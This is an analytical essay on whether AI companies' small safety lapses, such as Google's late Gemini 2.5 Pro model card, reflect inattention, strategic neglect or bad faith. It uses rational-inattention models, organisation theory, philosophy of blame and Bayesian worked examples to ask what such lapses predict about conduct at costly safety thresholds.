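# Inattention and bad faith as explanations of AI companies' small safety lapses

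## The claim that small lapses come from inattention

Companies that build advanced AI have made public promises about safety and have broken some that would have been very easy to keep. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and limits. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

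A lapse of this kind may show very little about the company. The people in charge may have been occupied with larger matters, and they might act quite differently if they had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. Or the lapse may show a good deal, since a company that skips something easy is hard to trust with something difficult. How far governments and the public can rely on AI companies' word depends in part on which reading is right.

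### Cheap commitments and costly thresholds

The companies at issue are *frontier developers*, which build AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They made some of their promises to governments. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that at a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best models of the day. In 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and others also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks. Other promises are in a *safety framework*, a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These commitments were voluntary, so a company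 that broke them mostly risked criticism.

Here, a *lapse* is any failure by a company to keep a promise, whatever the cause. Some promises are *cheap commitments*, which take little money or time to keep and do not weaken the company's position in the market. The standard example is a deadline for publishing a document. Other promises require little until a model crosses a line that the company set in advance, called a *costly threshold*. The company then has to delay or withhold a model, or add heavy safeguards, while its rivals carry on.

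Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework. It no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on safety, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

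Rewriting a policy is deliberate, so inattention is a poor explanation of those changes. It could explain only the small lapses.

### The argument, step by step

No single author seems to have set out the whole case for discounting small lapses, so the version below is a reconstruction from parts that appear in discussions of AI companies.

1. The people who run a frontier developer have limited attention and cannot keep every duty in mind.
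2. They give their attention to the matters where they think the most is at stake.
3. Cheap commitments look unimportant to them, so some of these commitments slip.
4. Decisions at a costly threshold look very important, so these decisions get close attention.
5. Therefore the usual cause of small lapses is missing at costly thresholds, and a small lapse says little about what the company will do there.

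The third premise needs some care because a commitment can be easy to keep and still important, like replacing the battery in a smoke alarm. If managers treat a safety report as trivial because it takes little effort to produce, they have misjudged the stakes, and an outsider might reasonably want to know whether they make that mistake elsewhere. It also matters why managers give the report such low priority. If they forget safety documents because they care little about safety, their inattention is real, but it is a symptom of an indifference that could well affect how they act at a threshold too.

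The fourth premise is only about attention. An executive who thinks hard about delaying a model will also think hard about what the company would lose by it. So even if every premise holds, the conclusion removes one reason to expect bad conduct at a threshold without giving any reason to expect good conduct.

A little probability makes "says little" more exact. Imagine two types of company, one that would keep its word at a costly threshold and one that would break it. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For a small lapse it is:

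P(small lapse | company would break its word) ÷ P(small lapse | company would keep its word)

If both types forget documents equally often, the ratio is 1, and an observer who hears about a late model card should not change their opinion of the company. The modest form of the argument implies a ratio close to 1. People who think that how a company handles easy duties predicts how it will handle hard ones put the ratio well above 1.

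A stronger version of the claim holds that small lapses go together with *good* conduct at thresholds, so the ratio falls below 1. This version also assumes that large decisions and small duties compete for the same limited attention. Suppose one company's safety staff fall behind on paperwork because they spend a month working out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while another company's staff hand in every document on time but never examine that question closely. Anyone who judged the two companies by their paperwork would put more trust in the one that had examined the weapon risk less carefully.

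That can happen, but the extra premise is demanding. It assumes that the pool is fixed, although a company can hire more people. It also requires that the larger matter that delayed the paperwork concerned safety. If the staff were busy with a product launch, the late document is not evidence in the company's favour.

### Other explanations of the same lapse

Suppose a company promised a model card for release day and published it three weeks late. *Inattention* means that nobody responsible had the duty in mind when it fell due. The main rival explanation is *strategic neglect*, which means that somebody did have it in mind but decided it was not worth fulfilling. *Bad faith* means that the company never intended to keep the promise, or knowingly broke it while claiming to keep it. Bad faith differs from strategic neglect in that it involves pretence. A company that openly announced "we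 have decided to skip this one" would be neglecting its promise without deceiving anybody.

Two more explanations involve neither forgetting nor cynicism. The staff may have remembered the card and wanted to publish it, but the tests overran or too few people were available to write it up. Or there may be an honest disagreement over what the company promised. The phrase "publicly report" has no date, so one reader may take it to mean on release day, since a report on a model's risks is less useful once the public has the model, while another may take it to mean at some point.

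So evidence against bad faith is not yet evidence for inattention. Nolan reported that in August 2025 a Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, not that it had overlooked one. This response comes closest to a disagreement over what Google had promised, though a company might say the same whatever the real cause. OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report for its model GPT-4.1 fits inattention even less well. Someone had thought about the duty to publish, since OpenAI announced the decision and gave a reason, whether or not it was a good one, that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

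The explanations also overlap. *Motivated inattention*, failing to look at a duty because looking would be inconvenient, falls between forgetting and neglect. In a company, different explanations can apply at different levels of management. An executive might knowingly leave the documentation team short of staff, and six months later an overworked member of that team might forget a deadline. The employee was inattentive and the team lacked capacity, but the executive's choice was strategic neglect. Such a lapse may have no single cause.

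It is also unclear whether a company that publishes a report late could easily have avoided the lapse. If it had finished the tests and only the write-up was missing, publishing on time would have taken little work. If the report was late because the company had not done the tests, the lapse was in the testing itself, which takes far more time and might have delayed the release.

### Hanlon's razor

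People who give a company the benefit of the doubt over a late document are, in effect, applying a rule of thumb known as Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) asked in *Hanlon's Razor* whether this is good advice, and said they knew of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examined it directly.

Hanlon's razor advises against attributing to malice what stupidity adequately explains. On a broad reading, "stupidity" covers any defect in what people know or how they think, including a lapse by someone who is normally attentive. "Malice" covers moral defects in general, including unwarranted self-interest that involves no wish to harm anyone. Inattention then counts as stupidity, and strategic neglect usually counts as malice. The rule applies only where both explanations are plausible, and it presumes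 stupidity until further evidence overturns that presumption. It does not obviously cover a company that lacked staff, or one that did not break its promise at all.

One defence of the razor is that it corrects a bias. Ballantyne and Ditto cite experiments in which people expected others to act on the worst motive available. They also cite experiments in which people attributed self-interest to their opponents on moral and political questions, especially when they were strongly involved in the issue themselves. Many of the people who track AI companies' promises are strongly involved, so the warning is fair. But these studies are about how people judge other people, not companies. A company that gains from releasing a model early has an obvious motive, and people don't need a special bias to suspect it of acting on that motive.

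A bias toward suspicion would not be enough to justify the razor. The razor would make judgments more accurate overall only if stupidity were more common than malice in the disputes where people use it, and Ballantyne and Ditto see no good reason to assume that. Some errors come from bad motives, and some from both bad motives and stupidity. Ballantyne and Ditto also point out that the razor invites abuse, because someone with bad motives who knows that observers are applying it has an incentive to look incompetent. A company does itself much less damage by admitting that it overlooked a problem than by admitting that it decided the problem wasn't worth the trouble.

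Observers can make two kinds of mistake: blaming malice for what was really stupidity, and blaming stupidity for what was really malice. Following the razor means making the second mistake more often in order to make the first less often, however harmful each one is. With frontier developers, both mistakes have serious consequences. Observers who treat every forgotten deadline as a betrayal may teach companies to promise less, while those who excuse every calculated omission as forgetfulness may end up relying on a promise that fails when a dangerous model is ready for release. Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that the rule should be used carefully, case by case, more like a scalpel than a machete. Observers can use it to decide where to start when a model card is late, but they need other evidence to establish why it was late.

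### Who holds parts of each view

Some critics openly favor the distrustful reading. The campaign group ControlAI keeps *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of broken promises and shifting statements by AI companies and their leaders, to show that their words do not always match their deeds. Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of 60 British lawmakers who signed a letter of protest about Gemini 2.5 Pro, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat such commitments as "optional". A list of lapses does not establish why they happened.

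On the other side, the closest thing to the third premise comes from *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, did not like the lawmakers' letter. Stein-Perlman argued that Google had perhaps not broken the pledge, since it named no date, that public release is a poor moment to focus on, partly because most of the risk comes from the models that companies use internally, and that other developers were doing far worse. After another participant set out the text of the pledges in detail, a reply in the thread conceded that Google had not fully complied, and added that its writer perhaps just didn't care much about these particular commitments.

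So people who worry a great deal about AI risk can regard a reporting pledge as minor, which makes it more believable that busy executives do too. But this is weak support for the inattention explanation, because nobody in that exchange claimed that Google forgot. One participant worried instead that the timing suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release.

*Richard Ngo's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a different idea. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was discussing whether Anthropic had broken a promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Ngo was more sympathetic to Anthropic than most, arguing that it is often hard to distinguish "current intentions" from commitments that extreme events might override, and both of these from "solemn vows". Many people in the forum's community, Ngo thought, hear a vow when the speaker means something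 much looser, and are then very upset when the speaker does something else. Ngo noted that the only written evidence in the Anthropic case was one offhand line in a blog post. Others replied that several people had formed the same firm impression from conversations with Anthropic's chief executive. One commenter found it strange that so many people would share a misunderstanding for years, and that it would happen to benefit the company.

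Ngo's distinction mainly supports the explanation from honest disagreement, but it also gives some support to inattention, since managers who think of a statement as a passing intention have little reason to schedule any follow-up. The distinction fits the Anthropic dispute better than the reporting pledges. Google signed those pledges by name at events that governments had organised for the purpose, so it was reasonable to read them as commitments.

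## What theories of limited attention predict

The case for discounting small lapses depends on how busy people divide their attention. Economists and organisation theorists have studied this for decades, mostly in work on prices, investments and factory managers. Their models yield fairly definite predictions, some of which support the case and some of which weaken it.

### Rational inattention

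Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled decision-makers who can take in and respond to information only at a limited rate. Even when information is freely available, they have to choose what to notice, and the theory assumes that they choose well, given what they stand to gain or lose. Some mistakes are then rational, because avoiding them isn't worth the attention it would take.

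*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) works out what this implies for someone choosing among a few distinct actions. The decision-maker starts with a belief about how likely each state of the world is. They decide how much to find out, and about what, then receive a more or less reliable signal and take the action that looks best. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), a recent application, defines the model's parameter λ (lambda) as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information acquired. The number of units is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would expect to ask.

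Take a manager who has to judge each week whether a safety document is due. Suppose that "due" and "not due" are equally likely, that judging correctly is worth s to the manager, and that judging wrongly is worth nothing. Let q be the chance of a mistake. Without any attention, q is 0.5. Lowering it costs λ times the uncertainty removed, so the manager chooses q to maximise:

s(1 − q) − λ[ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

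The first term is the expected reward and the second is the cost of attention. At the best q, a slightly lower error rate would cost exactly as much as it gained. This happens when ln((1 − q)/q) = s/λ, and rearranging gives:

q = 1/(1 + e^(s/λ))

How careful the manager is depends only on the ratio of the stake, s, to the cost of attention, λ. If s = 0.5λ, the manager makes a mistake about 38% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. If the stake is ten times as large, at 5λ, the error rate falls to about 0.7%. The manager acquires about 4% of the information needed for certainty at the lower stake and about 94% at the higher one. So a sensible manager could be careless about minor duties and very careful about major ones, as the argument for discounting small lapses requires.

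Real duties don't fall due half the time, though, and a manager who already thinks that nothing is due will rarely learn anything by checking. If a duty falls due in one week out of a hundred and everything else stays the same, the model implies that the manager does not check at all unless the stake exceeds λ × ln 99, or about 4.6λ. Below that level, they assume every week that nothing is due and miss the duty whenever it arises. At 5λ they still miss it about two-thirds of the time, but at 10λ they miss it less than half a percent of the time.

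Models also rarely cross thresholds that require costly action, such as withholding the model. Executives are unlikely to overlook a decision about withholding a model once it reaches them, but somebody first has to notice that the model may have crossed the threshold. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) argue in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, that the theory explains when and why people and policymakers prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics. By the same reasoning, a company might look too little for signs of a dangerous capability. However, my calculation above would be too pessimistic if false alarms did little harm. It treats an unnecessary check as no worse than a correct one, but an unnecessary alarm as being as bad as a miss. A company that feared a dangerous release far more than a wasted week of testing would be more alert than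 the calculation suggests.

Maćkowiak and colleagues also expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, where people have had time to learn where to look, and less well for new and quick one-time decisions. Drivers know where to find the traffic signs, but may look in the wrong place when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Publishing a model card is a repeated task, while the first model to approach a danger threshold is a new problem, even if the company has weeks to consider it. The theory is therefore more reliable for documents than for thresholds, and the argument depends on it holding for both.

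In experiments, higher rewards make people more accurate, but by much less than the formula predicts. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018), Dean and Neligh showed students a screen of red and blue balls and rewarded them for correctly judging which of two mixtures it was. There was no time limit, so the students could have counted the balls. In one experiment, 52 people earned between 5 and 95 points for a correct answer, and each point raised their chance of a prize. Average accuracy was 67% at the lowest reward and only 75% at the highest. If the formula held with a constant λ, a person who was right 67% of the time for 5 points would almost never be wrong for 95.

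Making the reward nineteen times larger thus removed only about a quarter of the errors. If managers resemble these students, a company that is careless about small duties will take more care over large ones, but the improvement may be much smaller than the fall from 38% to 0.7% suggests. Some students did little better than guess at any reward, while others were almost perfect even for 5 points. Among people who differ this much, carelessness when little is at stake is a fairly good guide to carelessness when more is. Unlike a student in the experiment, though, a company can give the task to someone else.

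### How a strategic company would behave

A strategic company is aware of the duty and weighs the cost of meeting it against the expected damage from missing it. Let c be the cost of keeping the commitment, p the probability that anyone punishes the company for a miss, and F the damage if they do. The company misses the duty whenever c > pF. With a voluntary commitment, pF may be tiny, so the company may miss even a cheap duty. Suppose a report takes $20,000 of staff time, and the company sees a one-in-ten chance that skipping it would bring bad publicity costing $100,000. The expected loss from skipping the report is only $10,000, so the company does not write it.

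To compare the two models, let L be everything the company expects to lose by missing the duty, including any penalty and any harm to others that it cares about. Noticing that the duty is due is then worth L − c, which replaces s in the formula. The table again assumes the simple case in which "due" and "not due" are equally likely.

| Loss from missing the duty (L) | Cost of keeping it (c) | Inattentive company | Strategic company |
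|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6λ | 0.1λ | misses it 38% of the time | keeps it |
| 5.1λ | 0.1λ | misses it 0.7% of the time | keeps it |
| 5.1λ | 0.5λ | misses it 1% of the time | keeps it |
| 5.1λ | 6λ | skips it on purpose | skips it on purpose |

Raising the loss from 0.6λ to 5.1λ almost eliminates the inattentive company's mistakes but doesn't affect the strategic company, which complies in both cases. Raising the cost from 0.1λ to 0.5λ changes very little for either. But once the cost exceeds the loss, the strategic company stops complying. Inattention therefore varies mainly with the loss from missing a duty, while strategic neglect varies mainly with the cost of complying. Fines are a poor way to tell the two apart, because a larger fine raises the loss and should reduce both kinds of lapse.

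When keeping the duty costs 6λ, the inattentive company behaves exactly like the strategic one, because it has no reason to check whether a duty is due if it would not keep it anyway. Some costly thresholds may be like this. The company's behavior there depends on how it weighs the loss from missing the duty against the cost of keeping it, not on how well it remembers its documents.

### From managers to companies

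A company's managers attend to different things. Herbert Simon, whose work started much of this literature, argued in 1947 that organisations influence decisions by directing what their members notice and ignore. In 1971 he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", which economists who study rational inattention still quote.

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described companies as coalitions whose members want different things and which avoid many conflicts by attending to their goals one at a time. If the factory wants a steady schedule and the sales staff want to satisfy every customer, managers deal with one demand first and the other later, without settling which matters more. A late model card fits this pattern quite well. The company attends to the launch and then to the paperwork, so the card appears a few weeks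 after the model, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A card that never appears fits less well, because the company should eventually get to it.

If a company attends to its goals in turn, late documentation is also only weak evidence of how it would choose between them. It can release a model today and document it next month, but it can't withhold a dangerous model it has already released. So when a model is dangerous and withholding it would be expensive, the company has to choose. A sceptic could fairly reply that it matters which goal the company always puts first.

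Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built these ideas into a more detailed theory. What managers do depends on which issues they focus on, and their focus depends on their situation. The company's rules, resources and relationships largely determine who faces which issue in which situation. Much of this sorting happens in what Ocasio calls procedural and communication channels, such as committee meetings, budget requests and regular reports. A meeting's agenda, length and location all affect what the participants consider. People who meet in a factory, for example, are more likely to think about production.

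According to the theory, whether a safety document comes out on time depends partly on who is responsible for it and which meeting it reaches. For example, a release committee might meet every Monday with a checklist that covers pricing, server capacity and marketing, while the model card belongs to a research team with no seat on the committee. The company could then miss the model card's due date even though several employees knew it and would have mentioned it if asked.

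Limited attention explains a first lapse better than a fifth. Ocasio points out that well-learned activities need little conscious attention, as when an experienced driver changes gear. A company that releases models every few months could make the card a fixed step in every release, and remembering it would then take little attention. Ocasio also cites field experiments in which people littered less where they saw a single piece of litter than where they saw none, apparently because the lone piece drew their attention to the norm against littering. Public criticism of one missing card might have a similar effect, so a company that had merely forgotten should do better the next time.

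### When large decisions crowd out small duties

The stronger claim, that small lapses go together with good conduct at thresholds, requires attention to become scarcer when something big comes up. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets the cost of information, λ, as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks. On this reading, λ rises at such times. If a duty has a stake of 2 and λ is 0.4 in a quiet month, the stake is 5λ and the manager errs 0.7% of the time. If a crisis raises λ to 4, the same stake is only 0.5λ and the error rate rises to 38%, although the manager values the duty as much as before.

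But a big decision does not always leave less attention for small tasks. In Matějka and McKay's model, a manager can use any amount of attention, and each additional unit is equally burdensome, so a hard decision about a dangerous AI model does not affect the paperwork. In Sims's 2003 model, total attention is limited, so giving more to one matter leaves less for another. The prediction that careful companies will have more small lapses requires a fixed limit, or at least that each additional unit of attention be more burdensome than the last.

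*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks. The burden on the employee depends on the total attention given and rises more steeply as that total grows, so giving more attention to one task makes it harder to give any to the others. A fixed number of hours is the extreme case, and it is easier to calculate.

When attention is limited, the more careful of two companies can be the later one with its paperwork. A safety team might have 40 hours a week to divide between examining a model's risks and writing documents. If the value of each task grows with the logarithm of the hours spent on it, so that every extra hour adds less than the one before, the team does best to divide its hours in proportion to the importance of the tasks. If the tasks are equally important, each gets 20 hours, and a document that needs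 10 hours is ready within the week. If early tests then suggest that the model could help someone build a weapon, examining the risk might become nine times as important as the documents. The team would then spend 36 hours a week on the risk and 4 on documents, and the same document would take two and a half weeks.

With 100 hours a week instead of 40, the documents would get 10 hours and the delay would vanish. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also suggests a remedy that needs no extra hours. In their model, an employer does best to make one person responsible for each task, and to give the most easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. Anyone can check whether a document appeared on time, but it is much harder to check whether somebody thought carefully enough about a weapon risk. A company that applied the model would give the documents to someone with no part in the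 risk work, so an alarming test result would not delay the documents much. A small company might have nobody to spare, but a large one that leaves both jobs with the same overworked people has chosen how much priority to give the documents.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports another argument against judging AI companies by punctuality. When an employer rewards a measurable task, employees shift attention to it from tasks that are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If journalists and campaigners judge AI companies by whether documents appear on time, the companies may meet their deadlines but neglect risk work that outsiders can't see.

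### Whether attention follows safety

None of these theories implies that the large matter taking up the team's time will be a safety problem, as it has been in the discussion so far. In the rational inattention formula, s is what the manager stands to gain or lose, and the public's stake counts only as far as the manager cares about it. If a dangerous release would cost the company a million dollars and everyone else a billion, a manager indifferent to the public would give it only the attention that a million-dollar loss warrants.

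Suppose the same 40-hour team also has to prepare a product launch, which the company considers nine times as important as either the documents or examining risks. The launch takes almost 33 hours a week, leaving fewer than 4 hours for each of the other two tasks, so the document takes nearly three weeks to finish. From outside, this looks much like the delay at the company that was busy with the weapon risk, but this delay is a warning, because the launch has cut the time for examining risks as much as the time for paperwork. A fixed budget therefore supports the reverse prediction when documents compete with risk work, but the opposite prediction when both compete with the launch.

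There are reasons to expect the launch to get more attention than safety work. Ocasio argues that a company's incentives steer managers toward the issues it values most, and that its beliefs about competition influence which rivals they watch. Bill Gates thought Microsoft's biggest challenge was to exploit the next shift in computer technology, and Ocasio uses this to explain why the company turned so quickly to the internet after Netscape's early success. Managers at a frontier developer who worry most about being overtaken would probably watch rival models more closely than their own safety documents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about measurement supports the same expectation, since a launch has a date and brings in revenue, while good risk work may produce nothing visible.

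Because the error rate depends on s/λ, an outsider who sees only the lapse may not be able to tell a manager who cares about the document but is overwhelmed from one who has plenty of time but hardly cares. Sometimes the outsider can make a reasonable guess about λ. Remembering a publication date, for example, takes only a calendar entry, so if a company keeps missing dates, a low s becomes the more plausible explanation. This reasoning does not apply when the staff remembered the date but the tests overran.

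### Forgetting and caring

Philosophers have debated the same problem as it arises in private life. Angela Smith's article *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) starts from a case in which Smith forgot a close friend's birthday. Smith had not chosen to forget, but felt at fault and apologised. What people notice and remember normally depends on what they judge to be important, so forgetting can show that someone does not care enough, and Smith thinks others may fairly criticise them for it. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, lists Smith among the defenders of attributionism, the view that people are responsible for conduct that reflects their value judgments. On this view, a lack of control matters only if it means that the conduct does not reflect those judgments. Volitionists, who oppose attributionism, tie responsibility to choice and control.

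If Smith is right, "we forgot" is a weak excuse for a company, because forgetting can reflect how little it cares. Companies seldom forget things that matter to them, such as charging their customers. But forgetting is unreliable evidence of not caring in any single case. Surgeons who care a great deal about their patients have left sponges inside them, which is why operating teams count the sponges. *Mnemonic agency?*, a philosophical essay on memory, makes the related point that people who care about not harming others through forgetfulness have strategies for checking their memories. A company's failure to take any such precaution is better evidence of indifference than the forgetting itself, especially after an earlier lapse.

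Gideon Rosen's *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) gives a reason to be slower to blame. Rosen argues that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. That requires an earlier failure, such as neglecting to check something, for which they are also to blame. If they did not realise at the time that they ought to check, they are to blame for not checking only if they are to blame for that ignorance too. Blame must therefore trace back to a moment when they knew better and went ahead anyway, and Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident of having found one.

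In a company, an investigator might start with the employee who missed the date, move to the manager who left the team short of staff, and then ask whether that manager foresaw the result. Companies leave records that private individuals often don't, such as rejected staffing requests and written warnings from employees. An investigator with access to these records might find the moment Rosen has in mind, though an outsider usually can't.

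Rosen's argument is about blame, but a government deciding whether to rely on a company's promise needs to predict whether the company will keep it. A manager who sincerely never saw why a safety report mattered may be blameless by Rosen's standard, and may overlook the next one for the same reason.

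## How much a small lapse says about conduct at a costly threshold

A government that wants to predict how a company will act at a costly threshold can treat a small lapse, such as a late document, as evidence. It can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far the lapse should change its opinion of the company. For each kind of company it might be dealing with, the government multiplies the probability it gave that kind before learning of the lapse by the probability that a company of that kind would have such a lapse. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

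### A worked example

In this example, a company is K if it would honour a costly threshold and D if it would not. An observer who doesn't know which kind a company is might put the odds at even, as if picking at random from 100 companies, half of them K and half D. Each of the 100 companies has one safety document due. The numbers that follow are invented, and only the pattern matters.

On the strategic reading, companies miss small duties because they decide the duties aren't worth the trouble, and companies that treat documents this way tend to treat thresholds the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 50 K companies (20%) and 30 of the 50 D companies (60%) miss the deadline. K companies are then 10 of the 40 late ones, so learning that a company is late lowers the chance that it is K from 50% to 25%.

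If inattention is the only cause, both kinds of company forget equally often. With a 40% chance of a lapse for each company, 20 K companies and 20 D companies are late, and the chance that a late company is K stays at 50%.

On the competing-attention reading, careful companies fall behind on paperwork because their staff are busy examining risks. Suppose there are 50 K companies and 50 D companies, and that 50% of the K companies and 30% of the D companies are late. Then 25 K companies and 15 D companies are late, so the chance that a company is K rises from 50% to 62.5% once we learn it is late.

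| Reading | Chance of a lapse if K | Chance of a lapse if D | Chance of K after one lapse | Chance of K after three lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 20% | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| Pure inattention | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Competing attention | 50% | 30% | 62.5% | 82% |
| Equal weight on each | 37% | 43% | 46% | 39% |

On every reading, 40 of the 100 companies are late, so the observer can't use a single late document to choose between the readings. What they conclude from it depends on which reading they already found plausible. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about a late model card, do the arithmetic correctly, and change their minds in opposite directions.

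An observer who finds the three readings equally plausible should average them. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.18, and the chance of K falls from 50% to about 46%. With these numbers, a lapse would leave the observer's opinion unchanged if they found competing attention twice as plausible as strategic neglect, and would improve it only if they found competing attention more than twice as plausible.

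Repeated lapses are more informative. After three independent lapses, the chance of K is about 39%, and the probability of the strategic reading rises from 33% to 44%. It becomes more probable because it divides companies most sharply into reliable and unreliable ones, which makes long runs of lapses more common. On that reading, about 11% of companies would miss three documents in a row, compared with about 6% if every company had the same 40% chance of a lapse.

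Independence is a strong condition, though. If one unfilled job caused all three delays, they tell the observer little more than one delay would. The duties the company fulfilled also count. If a company misses one document and publishes two on time, the estimate ends up at about 51%, almost where it started, so a list of broken promises is hard to interpret without a list of the kept ones.

### Separate, shared and competing processes

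Each set of numbers corresponds to a different account of how a company works. A lapse from inattention leaves the odds unchanged if the documents and the threshold decisions come from separate processes, with different people, routines and motives. Lapses are a bad sign if one process produces both. They can be a good sign if the two processes draw on the same people, so that more care in one means less in the other.

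Truck drivers' logbooks offer some evidence for separate processes. US law limits how long drivers may work, and inspectors check their logbooks at the roadside. Scott and Nyaga (2019), in *The effect of firm size, asset ownership, and market prices*, matched millions of these inspections with the going price of truck transport. When prices were high, and the temptation to break the rules was greater, drivers committed more intentional violations, such as driving past the legal limit, but not more unintentional ones, such as paperwork errors. This doesn't rule out a link between the two kinds of violation, because the drivers with the messiest logbooks could be the ones who most often exceed their hours.

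When separate processes govern small and large matters, a good record on the small ones is as uninformative about the large ones as a bad record. BP's refinery in Texas City is an example. An accident there in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can cause a disaster). BP had worked hard on personal safety and its injury rates had improved, which it wrongly took as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. An AI company that always publishes its documents on time could mislead outsiders, and itself, in the same way.

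There is more evidence for a shared process. *Non-financial corporate misconduct and earnings restatements* describes how a company's culture, company-wide internal controls, and pressure to improve financial results could connect violations in unrelated parts of the company. A manager under such pressure might both cut safety spending and exaggerate profits. In a sample of 48,946 company-years, a company penalized for something like a safety or environmental violation was about 7 percentage points more likely to correct its published accounts in a later year. The average chance of a later correction was 22%.

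Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, found a similar link. They collected US federal enforcement actions over product safety, competition law, the treatment of workers and pollution, then compared each company with others in its industry. Companies whose record was one standard deviation worse than average were 12.5% more likely to have to restate their accounts and 25% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. A company's record still predicted these problems after they accounted for who its chief executive was, so dishonest bosses don't fully explain the link.

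Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.18, the average in the worked example, makes a rare outcome about 18% more likely, which is in the same range as what Kedia and colleagues found. The ratio of 3 on the strategic reading would instead make one about three times as likely. The comparison is loose because their measure is a five-year average, which they chose partly to play down occasional violations, and it counts breaches of the law, not late voluntary documents. Their outcome is also another violation rather than a failure to give up a profitable product.

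Safety engineers have argued about the same question since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich proposed that many minor accidents and near misses come before each serious accident, and that all of them have similar causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) supports the second claim with evidence that near misses and accidents on Dutch railways had the same pattern of causes.

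A much larger study shows how easily the link can be overstated. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Taken alone, each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine the next year by 6.6. Once they allowed for hours worked and other kinds of incident, the figure fell to 1.37. For injuries that kept a worker off the job for some days, it fell from 1.10 to 1.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Much of the original link was due to size, since a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. Likewise, an AI company that releases twice as many models has twice as many documents that could be late, and it may also reach more thresholds. Observers should therefore compare the share of duties that companies miss rather than the number.

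BP's head office sent its refineries so many well-intentioned initiatives that they overloaded the staff, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel thought this "initiative overload" may have undermined process safety. The initiatives and process safety competed for the same people's time, as in the model of a safety team with 40 hours a week, but at BP the many lesser tasks may have crowded out the important one. Outsiders who saw only the completed initiatives would have had no reason to worry.

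If the staff were busy with a product launch instead of risk work, the numbers for competing attention plausibly reverse, with 30% of K companies late and 50% of D companies. An observer who thinks a launch is as likely a cause as risk work should give the two sets of numbers equal weight, so competing attention is no longer a reassuring explanation. In the worked example, this change lowers the chance of K after one lapse from 46% to about 42%.

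### The checklist argument

The same process could produce both small lapses and a failure to stop at a costly threshold, even if no one acts in bad faith. A company may intend to stop but be bad at following its own procedures. Its safety framework is in effect a checklist: run these tests by this date, compare the results with the threshold, tell these people, and stop if the model is over the threshold. If the company regularly skips the easy steps, it may also skip the one that would have shown it had to stop.

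The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that "getting the easy stuff right is in fact predictive" of getting hard things right. Its example is Anthropic, which the author thinks probably missed a publication duty for its model Claude Mythos in 2026. The author has little faith in the framework and thinks the details matter little for the risk of catastrophe, except as a sign that the company cannot follow a checklist. That worries the author because the checklist "might at some point include halting, melting, and catching fire", a joking term for an emergency shutdown. Staff would then be under at least as much time pressure and would face much harder judgments than whether a release counts as public.

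Explaining a lapse as inattention doesn't excuse it, because the same inattention could cause more serious mistakes. One commenter on the post suggested that a passage in Anthropic's document, which seemed to concede that the duty applied, might have been copied from an earlier document without anyone noticing what it implied. That would be an innocent mistake, but a company that copies text about its safety duties this way could also copy last year's test results, or last year's conclusion that a model is below the threshold.

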